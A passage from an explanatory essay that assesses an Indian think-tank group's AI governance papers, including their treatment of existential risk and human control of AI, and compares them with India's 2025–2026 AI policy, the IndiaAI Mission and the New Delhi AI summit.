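Their argument is mostly about who benefits from the warnings. It has some force against licensing, which can protect established companies from new competitors. It works less well against the letter, since a pause would have held back the leading companies most, and more than 1,000 researchers, technologists and public figures supported it. A company can also have a commercial reason to warn of a real danger. The group offered no technical argument that people could keep control of much more capable systems.

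The forum reply was more cautious. In 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, it described existential risks as "not immediate concerns, given the current state of AI". AI systems have become far more capable since then, so that reason is now weaker.

The *Pathway* paper mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like ability across many fields, as a possible source of geopolitical advantage. The prospect of that advantage might give a state reason to build larger models and buy more computing power. The paper does not consider whether a state could control such a system.

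Madhavan and Sahu left AGI out of their military survey because they considered it theoretical. They classed all mature AI as "narrow", meaning it performs specific tasks and cannot apply what it has learned to other tasks without significant human help. This is hard to reconcile with the *Pathway* paper, which had already described general-purpose systems that people could adapt to uses their makers never intended. Madhavan and Sahu come closest to discussing control in the survey's passage on machine learning, where they warn that unexpected behaviour can make systems less predictable and reliable.

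None of this shows what Sahu himself thinks about catastrophic risk. He discussed the *Pathway* paper with Rijesh Panicker and Bharath Reddy in *A Pathway to AI Governance*, an episode of Takshashila's podcast All Things Policy, but the episode's description attributes no particular view to him.

### India's AI policy in 2025 and 2026

Indian policy now resembles the *Pathway* recommendations in several ways. A February 2026 document from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, lists "innovation over restraint" as a principle of AI governance, alongside trust, putting people first, and fairness. The Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2024* (2025) describes the Indian approach as light-touch regulation combined with investment in Indian models.

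The IndiaAI Mission's spending is also similar to what *Pathway* recommended, which was public computing resources, better access to data and more support for AI talent. USISPF (2025), a US-India business group, lists the mission's seven parts as computing capacity, an innovation centre, a dataset platform, application development, skills, start-up finance, and safe and trusted AI.

The AI summit that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 had similar priorities. It was about AI's practical effects, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and one of the summit's working groups dealt with wider access to AI resources. The first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, was about existential risk from the most advanced AI.

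These similarities do not show that the paper influenced the government. Some of the group's ideas, including DEPA and the proposal for a cloud industry body, originally came from official bodies.

The group's approach also differs from the government's. Competition was the group's main concern and one of its five values, but none of the IndiaAI Mission's seven parts is specifically about it. The government emphasises Indian models, while the group wanted to fund useful open-source projects wherever they came from. For applications, the group looked to an American risk framework. India's proposed guidelines rely on existing laws and on technical tools that help detect problems and check compliance, according to NBR (2025), an American research institute that studies Asia.

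Under the government's people-first principle, humans should keep meaningful control over AI systems wherever possible, with effective oversight. *Pathway* includes no equivalent among its values, and the military survey contains no such recommendation.

India's data protection act, which the group cited as a basis for people's rights over their data, takes full effect only on 13 May 2027, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a newsletter for privacy professionals. The newsletter also reported in mid-2026 that India was signalling a shift on AI regulation.
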